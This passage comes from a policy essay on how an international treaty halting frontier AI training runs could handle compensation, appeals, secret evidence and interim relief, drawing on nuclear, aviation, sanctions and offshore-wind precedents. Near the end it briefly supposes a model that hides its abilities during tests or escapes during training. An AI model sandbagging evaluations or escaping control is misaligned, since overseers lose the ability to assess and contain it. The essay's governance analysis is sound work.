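A halt treaty would first need the body's consent to be sued. The treaty should name a tribunal where developers can bring claims in their own name, and the tribunal should exist before the body can issue its first order. The consent should also cover the collection of an award, so that the body could not claim immunity for its bank account after losing a case. It should extend to the body's evaluators and inspectors, who might otherwise be immune as individuals while the body denied responsibility for their mistakes.

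The treaty would also need a standard of fault. If it gave the body discretion to halt dangerous runs, judges would probably excuse all but the worst errors, as they did in MyTravel's case. Drafters who want developers to be able to win could instead give the body specific duties, such as sending the developer the test logs within a day of a halt order. A tribunal could find a breach of that duty without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

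Even then, most claims might fail as UPS's did. The treaty could address this by requiring the body to prove that it would have halted the run anyway. That would be fairer to developers, because the body knows more about its own deliberations, but it would also make the body pay in some cases where it would have lawfully halted the run. Whether the body should also pay for honest mistakes is a separate policy choice.

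Finally, the body would need enough money to pay compensation. If a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and a wrongful halt leaves them idle for 120 days, the rent alone comes to $576 million. An organisation funded like the Seabed Authority could not pay that from its ordinary budget, and under a clause like Article 174 the developer could not collect it from the members.

The treaty could require members to pay any award in fixed shares by a set date, or to build up a reserve before the body starts work. Governments would probably want a ceiling on each award, since they cannot predict how much a halted run will cost once the treaty is in force. A reserve would be safer for developers than a promise of future contributions, given how many members of the Seabed Authority don't pay what they already owe.

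A body without funds would also have a weaker case when a developer asked a tribunal to suspend a halt order. The Seabed Authority told the judges in Hamburg that they did not need to intervene early because compensation could cover any lost revenue. An AI body could make that argument only if it had the money to pay. Otherwise, the developer's losses might be permanent, and the tribunal would have more reason to let training resume before deciding whether the model was dangerous.

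## Who could appeal, and to whom?

A developer with a halted training run would usually rather get the order lifted than spend years suing for damages. Its first obstacle would be standing, the right to bring a case before a given court, tribunal or panel. Treaties on weapons, nuclear material and aviation mostly give standing only to states. The UN's terrorism sanctions list is an exception. Since 2009, people and companies on it have been able to ask an independent official to review their listing, and about 70 percent of completed requests have succeeded.

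### Treaties that hear only states

International inspectors visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the convention is an obvious model for an AI treaty. Its dispute clause, *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*, covers disagreements between member states, and between a state and the organisation that runs the convention. The two sides must first negotiate. The Executive Council of 41 member states may offer to mediate, ask the parties to choose a procedure or recommend a time limit, but it cannot impose a settlement under this clause.

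The parties can go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) if both agree, but the court hears cases only between states, so this does not help a state whose dispute is with the organisation. *Article VI*, an analysis of the nearly identical clause in the nuclear test-ban treaty, explains that the organisation could at most ask the court for a non-binding opinion. It adds that a state cannot use the clause to delay an inspection or a demand to correct a breach. If a halt treaty copied this clause, Norway could negotiate with the international body about the Canadian developer's run, but it could not force a ruling on the halt.

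Under INFCIRC/153, the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state can take the agency to binding arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to appoint one.

However, paragraph 22 excludes the most serious disputes. Under paragraph 19, the IAEA's Board of Governors can find that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A state cannot seek arbitration over that finding or the Board's response to it. It can only try to reassure the Board beforehand, or use paragraph 21 to ask the same Board to consider the question.

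The IAEA Board has to show only that its inspectors cannot rule out the diversion of nuclear material, not that any diversion took place. MIRI's pause clause puts a similar burden on the developer. Under an AI treaty modelled on INFCIRC/153, Norway could seek arbitration over whether inspectors may copy the training code, but not over whether the model is too dangerous to train further.

Paragraph 18 already lets the Board demand immediate action to verify where the material is, even if a dispute is under way. A Board that suspects a weapons programme can therefore act without waiting for three arbitrators, so it doesn't need the exclusion for urgency, the usual reason for such a rule. The exclusion mainly protects the Board from being overruled later. An AI treaty could keep the equivalent of paragraph 18 and drop the exclusion.

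Some older safeguards agreements cover only particular nuclear items and have three parties. Any party can request arbitration, and each party concerned appoints an arbitrator (Fisher, 2023). If Norway, Canada and the international body all signed such an agreement for a large data centre, Canada could request arbitration even if Norway preferred not to take part.

### From a council of states to a court

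At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, a state can take a disagreement with another state to the Council, which has 36 elected member states. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, the losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), or to arbitrators if both sides prefer.

In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airports and airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization in October. The four states objected that the Council could not hear the case because the real dispute was not about aviation and Qatar had not tried to negotiate. The Council rejected the objections in June 2018 by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. The four states appealed to the International Court of Justice, which ruled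 against them two years later, according to its *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020).

By then the airspace had been closed for 37 months, and nobody had decided whether closing it was legal. Qatar's neighbours reopened it in January 2021 as part of a political deal. Qatar Airways had lost the routes but had no standing under Article 84. After the ruling, the airline said it would pursue compensation, Nepali Times reported.

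The court described its task as deciding whether the Council's decision was correct, which sounds like a thorough review. Its approach to the technical questions a halt would raise is less clear, because the Qatar case raised mainly legal ones.

An appeal over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 may clarify whether the International Court of Justice (ICJ) will re-examine the facts behind a decision by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible for shooting down the plane over Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. ICAO says this was the first time its Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. Russia appealed to the ICJ that September, challenging the Council's factual findings as well as its jurisdiction and procedure (AP, 2025). If the court re-examines the evidence about the missile, the host state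 of a halted training run could hope for a similar review of a faulty test that led to the halt.

Article 84 covers only disagreements between states, so Norway could not use a clause modelled on it to bring a case against the international body. Norway would have to bring its case against another member, perhaps the one that proposed the halt. Fisheries law has a more direct solution. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague has administered two review panels between states and an international organisation under the South Pacific fisheries convention (PCA (2025)). In both, a member state had objected to the organisation's decision.

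### Inspectors reviewing other inspectors

Port inspectors can detain a foreign ship they consider unsafe. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement among European and Canadian maritime authorities, officials from other countries can review the detention. These officials do the same job as the inspector, so they need little technical help.

The Paris MoU's *Detention review panel procedure* is meant for owners who decline to use the national appeal system. The owner complains to the flag state, where the ship is registered, or to a private inspection company authorised to act for that state. Either can ask the port authority to reconsider. If the port authority refuses, they can request a panel of the Paris MoU secretariat and four national authorities chosen in rotation. The port state and the flag state cannot sit on the panel, which works from documents and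 finishes within 30 days.

The panel cannot free a ship. The flag state has 120 days from the ship's release to apply, so the ship has normally sailed by the time it applies. The panel's findings are not binding, but they may persuade the port authority to correct its inspection records. A correction helps the owner because a recorded detention tends to bring more inspections.

The Indian Ocean MoU's *Detention Review Panel* bars shipowners from using the panel's findings to claim financial compensation. This probably makes officials more willing to criticise a colleague. But an AI developer that won before a similar panel would have to prove the same mistake again to get compensation.

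Private inspection companies could have a useful role in AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers. A halt treaty could let a verifier appeal against a halt if it had cleared the model. The verifier would know the evidence well, but it would be defending its own work, and the developer would be paying it.

### The UN sanctions Ombudsperson

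The Ombudsperson reviews requests to leave the UN Security Council's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State group. States must freeze the assets of everyone on the list and stop them from travelling. A committee with the same 15 members as the Council decides who is on the list.

A listed person or company applies directly, and the UN Security Council (2024) forbids governments from applying on someone's behalf. The Ombudsperson collects information from states, then questions the applicant, usually in person, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation.

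If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, it stays unless a committee member proposes removing it. If he recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee has considered the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. One hostile government therefore cannot block a removal in the committee. But a member can still refer the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto the removal.

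By September 2024 the process had produced 102 decisions, 71 of which granted the request (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). Some of those 71 listings may have been right when made, because some people may have left a terrorist group since then.

The Ombudsperson's independence is incomplete. He must not take instructions from any government, but his mandate lasts only 36 months at a time (United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024)). Malanjum, who held the post, wrote that the office still lacked full control of its administration. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have a weaker option, the Focal Point, an office that receives removal requests and passes them on.

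Among international bodies, the Seabed Disputes Chamber gives companies stronger direct access, because its judges can issue binding rulings. The table shows what each model would mean for the Canadian developer in Norway.

| Model | Who would have to act for the developer | What a successful challenge would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Norway or Canada | Negotiations, perhaps with mediation |
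| IAEA safeguards agreement | Norway | A binding award, but not on the central finding of danger |
| ICAO and the ICJ | Norway or Canada, against another state | A binding judgment |
| Paris MoU | Norway, or an authorised private inspector | A request that the authority reconsider |
| UN Ombudsperson | Nobody; it applies itself | Release after 60 days, unless the member states stop it |

### When there is no international appeal

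A developer with no right of appeal under the halt treaty would turn to the courts of the state that carried out the order. Those courts could not cancel the body's decision, but they could examine what their own government had done. Two European disputes about sanctions show that such cases can have very different outcomes.

The first is the *Bosphorus* case, in which Ireland eventually won a dispute over the Turkish airline's leased aircraft. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005), the company had only two aircraft, both leased from the Yugoslav state airline for $150,000 a month each. One flew to Dublin for maintenance in May 1993. After the company paid the bill, officials stopped the aircraft as it waited for permission to take off.

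Ireland asked the UN committee in charge of the Yugoslav sanctions what to do, and the committee replied that Ireland should already have impounded the aircraft. Turkey asked for the aircraft back and promised to impound it at home. Ireland was willing to return it, but the committee refused. The judgment describes only the two governments corresponding with the committee.

The Irish courts sided with the airline. In June 1994 the High Court ruled that the sanctions did not cover the aircraft, because the airline controlled it, not the aircraft's Yugoslav owner. The minister then detained it on another ground. The High Court cancelled that order in January 1996, because the minister had taken too long and had neglected the rights of an "innocent" company. In February the Supreme Court refused to keep the aircraft grounded during a further appeal. By then the four-year lease had about three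 months left. That July the EU's highest court held that the sanctions had required the first impounding.

Peace talks led the Security Council to suspend some of the sanctions in September 1994, but the suspension did not cover aircraft that states had already impounded. Yugoslavia's airline could therefore fly again while its blameless Turkish customer could not. A halt treaty could easily produce the same result if the body relaxed a general limit on training but left in place its orders against individual runs. The treaty should make an individual order lapse when the rule it enforces lapses.

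The second dispute had the opposite outcome. In 2001 the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorism list, and the EU froze his assets. He had no hearing and did not see the evidence against him. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him. The court held that the EU had to respect his rights to a defence, to judicial review and to property even when carrying out a Security Council decision.

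Kadi's victory had little immediate effect, because the court left the freeze in place for three months to let the EU correct its procedure. The EU sent him a summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again. The UN removed him in October 2012 after he applied to the Ombudsperson. In 2013 the EU's highest court upheld a second ruling in his favour, because there was not enough evidence for any of the allegations against him.

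The two results differ partly because the human rights court trusted the EU's protection of rights, whereas the EU's judges found nothing comparable at the UN. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009, 15 months after the first *Kadi* judgment, which many lawyers see as a main reason for the change. The EU court still did not consider the new procedure an adequate substitute for a court.

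Norway is outside the EU, so *Kadi* would not bind its judges. Rulings of the European Court of Human Rights do bind Norway, and in *Al-Dulimi v Switzerland* (2016) that court held that Switzerland should have let its courts check whether a UN sanctions listing was arbitrary. A Norwegian judge would therefore have good grounds to examine a halt if no other body could review it.

Relying on national courts would be dangerous for everyone, though. If a Norwegian judge cancelled Norway's order, the international order would remain, and Norway would have to disobey either its own court or the treaty. Under MIRI's drafts, continuing the run against the body's order might even expose the data centre to attack by other members. Courts in different countries would also rule differently, so developers would choose where to train partly by which judges were most likely to overturn a halt.

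### A host state that will not help

If only states can appeal, a developer depends on a government that may want to stay on good terms with the international body, or may welcome having the electricity back for other users.

The *Barcelona Traction* case (1970) concerned a power company that was registered in Canada, operated in Spain and belonged mostly to Belgian shareholders. Belgium sued Spain at the ICJ over the company's forced bankruptcy. The court held that only Canada could bring a claim for harm to the company. Canada had stopped pursuing the matter years earlier, which the court said it was free to do. Similarly, Turkey asked for the release of Bosphorus's aircraft in 1993 but made no submissions when the company's case reached the human rights court.

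Supporters of requiring a state sponsor usually argue that it filters out weak appeals and keeps companies from tying up the body in litigation. The Ombudsperson accepted only 111 petitions in about 14 years, which suggests that the risk is small. Far fewer companies can afford a frontier training run than can end up on a terrorism list. But frontier AI developers have better lawyers, so a halt treaty might still need a quick preliminary check that an appeal raises a serious point.

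There is no good reason to copy the Ombudsperson's ban on applications by governments, which suits a system in which a listed person's own government may be an enemy. A host state that enforces a halt may face compensation claims and want a ruling to protect itself. The treaty could let the developer, the host state and the owner of the chips each appeal, and combine their cases if more than one does. The others could then appeal even if the developer stays silent to keep officials' goodwill, as Anthropic may have done in June 2026.

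Customers and competitors have weaker claims to standing. Their losses are less direct, and a competitor might appeal only to see the halted developer's evidence. Both groups could send written comments instead.

### Rival states as judges

Aviation shows the problem with asking a council of states to judge a dispute. The ICJ noted in the Qatar case that ICAO Council members represent governments and lack the independence of judges. The Chicago Convention stops a state from voting on its own dispute, but its allies and rivals can vote. Russia dismissed the MH17 decision as driven by "opportunistic political motives" and complained that the Netherlands, one of the two states bringing the case, had overseen the investigation (Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025)). An accused state would allege political motives whatever the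 evidence showed, but the allegation is harder to answer when governments decide the case.

The conflict of interest would be worse with AI. A government voting to uphold a halt might be protecting its own developers from a competitor, and the states with the strongest developers would probably insist on seats.

The Paris MoU's rule excludes the two states most directly involved from reviewing the case. The Tokyo MoU's *Appeal procedures*, which cover Asia and the Pacific, do the same and select three authorities in alphabetical order, so nobody can choose friendly ones. A halt treaty would need to exclude more states, including any with a developer close enough to the halted one to benefit from the delay. That would usually exclude both the United States and China.

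Each of those two governments might refuse to let a panel on which it had no seat release the other's most advanced models. Arbitration offers a compromise, since each side could appoint one member. The third member, the chair, would then often cast the deciding vote, so how that person is chosen would matter more than anything else about the panel. States could agree on a short list of acceptable chairs before the first halt and draw one by lot for each appeal. Agreeing on a chair after a halt would be much harder, because each state would know which side it wanted to win.

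### Skilled reviewers without ties to competitors

A reviewer would have to judge whether a test result showed a real danger. Many of the people best able to make that judgment are current or former employees of frontier developers, or own shares in them. An engineer with shares in a competitor could make money by keeping a run halted, while one who hopes to be hired by the halted developer has an incentive to let it resume.

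Current government evaluators would probably make the best reviewers. A panel could borrow two from the AI institutes of countries not involved in the case, as the Paris MoU borrows ship inspectors, and add a judge as chair. The evaluators would understand the tests and would not depend on any developer for their pay. They should have to declare their investments and past employers, and wait a year or two before joining a developer whose case they had heard.

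Such a panel would have its own bias, because evaluators who use the same tests at home may be reluctant to call a test faulty, and may expect colleagues abroad to review their work next. An outside scientist with no government post could reduce this risk. For the nerve-agent result, that could be an academic chemist, who would not need to know much about AI to judge whether the model's plans would work.

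An institute that helped design or run the disputed test should not supply a reviewer. Few governments have large testing teams, and those teams often work together, so the body should leave some of them out of the original evaluation.

### Secret evidence

The evidence for a halt may be secret for at least three reasons. It may come from a state's intelligence service. It may include dangerous details, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. It may also reveal the exact test questions, which would let the developer train the model to pass without making it safer.

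The Ombudsperson has made 22 arrangements with states for access to classified information. Under the rules, he cannot reveal what a state has told him in confidence unless the state agrees in writing. Applicants now receive an edited version of his report, but only after the committee has decided. An applicant may therefore lose because of an allegation they never had a chance to answer.

States also cannot be forced to share what they know. Malanjum reports that seven states did not reply to the Ombudsperson in the two cases that finished between March and September 2024.

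The second *Kadi* ruling offers a better way to handle secret evidence. The EU court said that judges must be able to see the evidence and decide how much of it the affected person can safely see. If the authorities withhold it from the judges, the judges must decide the case without it. For a halt, this rule would make a government choose between showing its intelligence to a few cleared reviewers and risking that the order is overturned. Some governments would rather lose the order, so the rule would occasionally allow a dangerous training run to resume. But without the rule, any state could keep a rival's run halted by claiming to have evidence that it would not show to anyone.

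British and Canadian courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the person who is not allowed to see it. An advocate for a halted developer would need a technical expert with the same clearance. In the nerve-agent case, such an expert could have read the evaluators' logs and found that the model had seen the answers, without revealing the questions to the developer.

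Dangerous details and test questions are easier to keep from the developer than secret intelligence is, because the developer can answer the main allegation without them. It could learn that its model had produced a plan for a nerve agent, how often and under which conditions, without seeing the plan. The panel could also order a second test with new questions, which would settle more than arguing about the old ones.

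### What should the reviewer decide?

A reviewer could ask whether the order was lawful, whether the evidence at the time justified it, or whether the model is dangerous now. In the nerve-agent example, the order may have been lawful but unjustified by the evidence at the time, and a new test might still find the model dangerous. The developer would then have a good claim for compensation but no right to resume training.

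A review limited to whether the halt was lawful is unlikely to produce a technical error, but it offers little help to a developer if the body followed its procedure correctly and relied on a flawed test.

The Ombudsperson asks roughly whether there is enough reason now to keep someone on the list. Malanjum stresses that this is not a review of the original decision. For a training run, a fresh review like this is the most useful for getting the chips back into use, but it leaves open whether the body made a mistake. The reviewer could also do the greatest harm under this approach, since a wrong answer would release a dangerous model. The approach in the *Chevron* case, which allows later evidence about the danger at the time of the order, falls between a fresh review and a review of the original decision.

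These questions could be divided between two bodies. Technical reviewers could decide whether the run may resume, and a court could decide later whether the order was lawful and justified and whether anyone owes money. This would let engineers concentrate on the model while it is halted. The court would need the reviewers' findings as evidence, so the treaty should not copy the Indian Ocean rule against using such findings in compensation claims.

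A court that finds an order unlawful also needs some discretion over when to lift it. If the director signed a halt that only the council could approve, lifting it at once might be reckless. The court could instead keep the halt in force for a few days while the council votes. In *Kadi*, the EU court kept an unlawful measure in force for three months. The period would have to be short and not renewable, or the body could treat its own rules as optional.

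Every form of review depends on written reasons. In 2020 the ICJ told the ICAO Council that the Court could best handle future appeals if the Council's decisions set out their legal and factual grounds. A council of states may find this difficult, because its members can vote the same way for different reasons. An AI council could avoid this problem by voting on a draft of the reasons together with the order.

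## Would training stay stopped during an appeal, and how fast could one be decided?

Many appeals last longer than a frontier training run. If an appeal automatically suspended the halt order, a developer could finish the run before the appeal was decided. If the order stayed in force, even a developer with an excellent case might win long after its model was no longer worth finishing. Whether training stays stopped during an appeal would therefore settle many disputes in practice, whatever the reviewers decided.

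### Which orders stay in force?

An appeal has "suspensive effect" if it freezes the order being appealed. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention on aviation, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduce, an ICAO Council decision on whether an international airline is complying with the convention stays in force during an appeal, unless the Council chooses otherwise. An appeal against any other Council decision suspends it.

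Suspending a decision during an appeal helps whichever side wants delay. In 1971 Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council that India had closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. On 29 July the Council decided that it could hear the case. India had 60 days to appeal to the International Court of Justice and did so on 30 August. It lost almost a year later, in August 1972, and the ruling settled only whether the Council could hear the case (International Court of Justice, 1972). If a treaty suspended the halt during every appeal, Norway could dispute the international body's jurisdiction, and the Canadian developer could finish training while the judges considered the appeal.

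The EU has the opposite rule. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a challenge in the EU's courts does not suspend the measure, but the judges may suspend it if they think the circumstances require it. The applicant has to show a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm before the judgment, and the judges then weigh the interests on both sides. They rarely treat lost money as irreparable unless the company might not survive, because the company can in theory claim damages later. In practice, MyTravel and Schneider claimed large sums from the EU and recovered almost nothing.

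In June 1999 the president of the EU's lower court refused to suspend a ban on virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, while the court heard Pfizer's challenge. Officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, though scientists disagreed about the risk. The president held that public health came before Pfizer's commercial losses. The court upheld the ban in 2002, so even if Pfizer had won, it would have waited more than three years for the ban to be lifted.

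A halt treaty could keep emergency orders in force during an appeal and suspend penalties, but the body would then have a reason to label a penalty an emergency order. The reviewer should therefore be able to suspend an emergency order or enforce a penalty while the appeal is pending. American nuclear procedure does not allow an order to be suspended while a challenge to its immediate effect is pending, but a British tribunal can suspend an inspector's notice.

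### A formula for interim relief

A temporary ruling that protects one side until the main decision is called interim relief. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reduced the American test for it to a formula. A maker of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor, and a judge had ordered it to keep the contract going until trial. Posner, an appeals judge, reasoned that somebody ruling in a hurry will sometimes be wrong, and should choose the course whose mistakes would cost less. A judge should grant interim relief only if:

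P × (harm to the applicant if refused) > (1 − P) × (harm to the other side if granted)

P is the applicant's chance of winning the main case. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing relief, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Both sides include harm to outsiders.

Harm counts only if money cannot repair it later. The distributor held unsold staplers worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. Posner found its loss irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages. He gave less weight to the difficulty of measuring the loss, since a court that has to guess is as likely to award too much as too little. That reasoning would weaken a halted developer's case, because its main complaint would probably be that nobody can measure the value of a lost lead over its rivals. The developer would have a stronger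 argument if it could show that the international body had no money to pay an award.

Suppose the developer has a 60 percent chance of winning and would lose $200 million irrecoverably while it waits. Suppose also that lifting a justified halt too early would cost other people $100 million. The left side is 0.6 × $200 million, or $120 million. The right side is 0.4 × $100 million, or $40 million. The left side is larger, so training should resume.

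Now suppose that resuming a run the body was right to halt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm to others is then $1 billion, and the right side rises to $400 million. Training should stay stopped, even though the developer will probably win. To resume training during the appeal, the developer would need a chance of winning above 83 percent, which is $1 billion divided by the sum of the two harms, $1.2 billion.

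| Chance that resuming a justly halted run causes the disaster | Expected harm | Chance of winning the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 99.8% |

A judge has no available test for determining which of these rows applies, even though the developer's case goes from easy to hard between the first row and the second.

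The formula can also understate the danger, because P is the chance that the developer wins the appeal, not the chance that the model is safe. Suppose the body's director signed an order that only the council could issue. The developer might have a 95 percent chance of winning, and the formula would then count only 5 percent of the danger, even though who signed the order has no effect on how dangerous the model is. When an order has a fault of this kind, the reviewer should estimate the danger separately.

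### Would this make every halt unreviewable?

Courts sometimes let a small chance of disaster decide a case. During the Second World War, an American railway asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that supported its mine. The trial judge refused because a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. In 1946 the appeals court reversed the decision and wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) discusses this ruling as a precedent for lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The plaintiffs feared that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

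None of the courts had ruled on that fear by the time Johnson wrote. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN, the international organisation that runs the collider, had immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused interim measures in a short email that gave no reasons. Johnson doubts that a judge who tried to assess the physics would have done much better, because a first hearing might come within ten days and every expert would have either their job or their life at stake.

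Johnson also shows how little cost-benefit arithmetic helps. If human extinction is an infinite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Posner had tried to avoid this by valuing extinction at $600 trillion when he assessed an American collider, and calculated a net loss to society of $100 million. Johnson raised the collider's assumed research benefit from $250 million a year to $350 million and cut the assumed value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have reduced the total value of all lives by too much, but correcting this still leaves a gain of a little under $1 billion.

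If the body only had to mention extinction, it would therefore win every request for interim relief. The developer could likewise claim that its model might have prevented a pandemic, or that a more reckless rival would now finish first. Both sides of the formula would then be enormous, and the formula would not help the judge decide.

The reviewer should probably ignore any alleged harm that the parties cannot support with evidence about this particular run. The body would also have to explain how the harm it fears could happen before the main ruling, since interim relief lasts only until then. A model that can help design a nerve agent is dangerous mainly once people can use it, so a few more weeks of training in a guarded building would add less risk than releasing it. But if the body fears that the model will escape during training, that could happen within those few weeks.

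Someone reviewing a halted AI training run has an advantage over the collider judges, because evaluators can test a saved checkpoint without training it further. The collider's critics could test their theory only by running the machine.

### The offshore wind orders

American judges had to decide how much weight to give a serious but vaguely described danger. In 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases federal waters for energy projects, issued seven stop orders against five wind farms already under construction. *Five for Five* (2026), an account by the law firm Troutman, describes most of the episode.

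The first order stopped Empire Wind, off New York, in April 2025 over environmental concerns that BOEM did not disclose. The government withdrew the order in May, after a widely reported deal between the White House and New York's governor about gas pipelines. The developer said the delay cost $200 million.

BOEM halted Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, on 22 August, when it was 80 percent complete. This time the government cited national security but gave no details. The delay cost about $2.3 million a day, according to Power Technology's *Revolution Wind project resumes*. The developer sued, and on 22 September Judge Royce Lamberth issued a preliminary injunction, the American form of interim relief, which let work resume. The government did not appeal.

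On 22 December BOEM halted both projects again, along with three others. The orders were for 90 days, and BOEM could extend them indefinitely. It cited a classified military assessment and gave no notice or hearing. All five developers sued and got injunctions before the 90 days were over.

| Project | Share built | Suit filed | Injunction | Days from order | Reported daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
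| Revolution Wind | 87% | 1 January | 12 January | 21 | At least $1.44 million |
| Empire Wind | 60% | 1 January | 15 January | 24 | Not available |
| Coastal Virginia | Almost 70% | 23 December | 16 January | 25 | Over $5 million |
| Vineyard Wind | 95% | 15 January | 27 January | 36 | $2 million |
| Sunrise Wind | 45% | 6 January | 2 February | 42 | $1 million to $2.5 million |

Most of the cost figures come from the developers' court filings, as Utility Dive (2026) and Construction Dive reported. In its motion, Sunrise put its loss at over $1 million a day, but Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Offshore Wind Ban Blocked for Fifth Time by US Judge* (2026) gave $2.5 million. For the four projects with a daily figure, multiplying it by the days stopped gives a combined loss of roughly $270 million to $330 million. The true total may be higher. Fortune (2026) reported that the Virginia project was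 losing about $5 million a day on ships alone, and that analysts put its costs from the order at about $225 million a month.

The government argued that judges should defer almost completely to it on national security, and that security should override the other parts of the test for an injunction. It also said the developers were losing only money and could sue for breach of contract later. An international body defending a halt would probably make similar arguments.

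Four judges heard the five cases, and none accepted these arguments. The government gave them a sealed statement of the military evidence that the developers could not see. Several judges noted that the alleged danger came from operating turbines, yet BOEM had stopped construction and let finished turbines keep running. Judge Brian Murphy called this "irrational", according to E&E News' *Judge stays feds' Vineyard Wind stop order*. Several also asked why BOEM had waited about a month after its military briefing if the danger was urgent, and why it had sent nearly identical orders to five different projects. According to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026), the courts also asked why work could not continue while officials addressed their concerns.

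These questions also apply to a halted training run. A body that stopped training but let the developer's staff keep using the checkpoint would have trouble explaining what risk the halt was meant to prevent.

The judges accepted that delay could do lasting harm, partly because the ships that install turbines are scarce. Vineyard Wind had its ship only until 31 March and told the court that it needed a ruling by 30 January. The ruling came three days before that. An AI developer whose lease on a cluster is about to run out could make a similar argument, although replacement chips would be easier to find than another ship.

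Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in February that the government would appeal, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Trump administration to appeal court rulings allowing offshore wind projects to resume* (2026). The government then let the deadlines pass. Tony Irish, a former Interior Department lawyer, told Bittle in *The US offshore wind industry finally gets a break* that failing to appeal would be surprising if the security concern had been real. Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational* reported that Revolution Wind began supplying electricity in March and reached full capacity by November.

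The project could still be stopped. *Trump administration seeks to rescind approval for Revolution Wind* (Moritz, 2026) reports that in October the government asked to rescind the project's approval. Each injunction covered only one order, and the judges would not supervise what BOEM did next. An AI developer that won its appeal could likewise be halted again the following week on a new ground. The treaty could send any second order straight to the reviewers who lifted the first, since they would know whether the ground was really new.

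These cases are weaker evidence about how judges would treat a real AI emergency. BOEM had approved the projects after years of review and then said almost nothing about what had changed. Troutman points out that a detailed assessment of each site might have led to a different result. Radar interference, which the developers had experience reducing, is also a much smaller danger than a weapon of mass destruction. An AI body with a specific, alarming test result would have a much stronger case than BOEM did.

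Going to court was also slower than negotiating. The quickest December injunction came 21 days after the order, while Anthropic got its models back after 18 days in June 2026 without suing.

### Resuming on conditions

A reviewer can choose an option between a full halt and a full restart. Under the law of the sea, a state that detains a foreign fishing boat in its waters must release it promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If the state refuses, the boat's flag state can usually ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the release. The judges decide only whether the detaining state must release the boat and how large the bond should be, while the case about illegal fishing continues in the national courts.

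In its first such case, in 1997, the tribunal ordered Guinea to release the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been refuelling fishing boats off Guinea's coast. The judges ruled 21 days after the application and set a bond of $400,000, on top of the value of the fuel Guinea had already taken. But the two sides argued about the wording of the bank guarantee, and the ship did not leave until 28 February 1998, almost three months after the judgment. An AI treaty could avoid this kind of delay by including standard wording for the guarantee in an annex.

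A bond suits fishing because the boat and the likely fine can both be valued in money. A developer could not post a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe, and the money would be useless afterwards. A bond could still make the developer keep its promises. For example, the developer might forfeit $500 million if it trained outside an agreed schedule or moved the weights.

Those promises would do more for safety than the bond. But the Hamburg tribunal has been reluctant to impose such conditions. In the *Volga* case of 2002, Australia wanted a Russian fishing boat released only if it carried a tracking device and its owners identified themselves. The judges held that the convention's fishing rules allowed only financial conditions. Under the convention's pollution rules, though, a state can refuse to release a ship, or send it to the nearest suitable repair yard, if releasing it would create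 an unreasonable threat to the marine environment. A halt treaty should explicitly give its reviewers that choice.

The reviewers might let the training run use the next one percent of its planned computation and then require a pause. Outside evaluators would repeat the disputed test on the new checkpoint, and training would continue only if the result had not worsened. The weights would stay in the building, and nobody could use the model for other work. This arrangement would suit a worry about an ability that grows gradually, but not a model that might hide its abilities during tests or do harm while still in training.

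A simpler measure is to keep the run stopped but let the developer use the chips for something else. That reduces the developer's harm in Posner's formula without adding to the danger weighed against it. With less harm to show, the developer would find interim relief harder to win, but would also have less need for it.

### How fast can a tribunal decide?

The quickest international tribunal is probably the one the Court of Arbitration for Sport has run at the Olympic Games since 1996. Its arbitrators normally rule within 24 hours of an application, which they can do because they are already in the host city and the questions are usually narrow.

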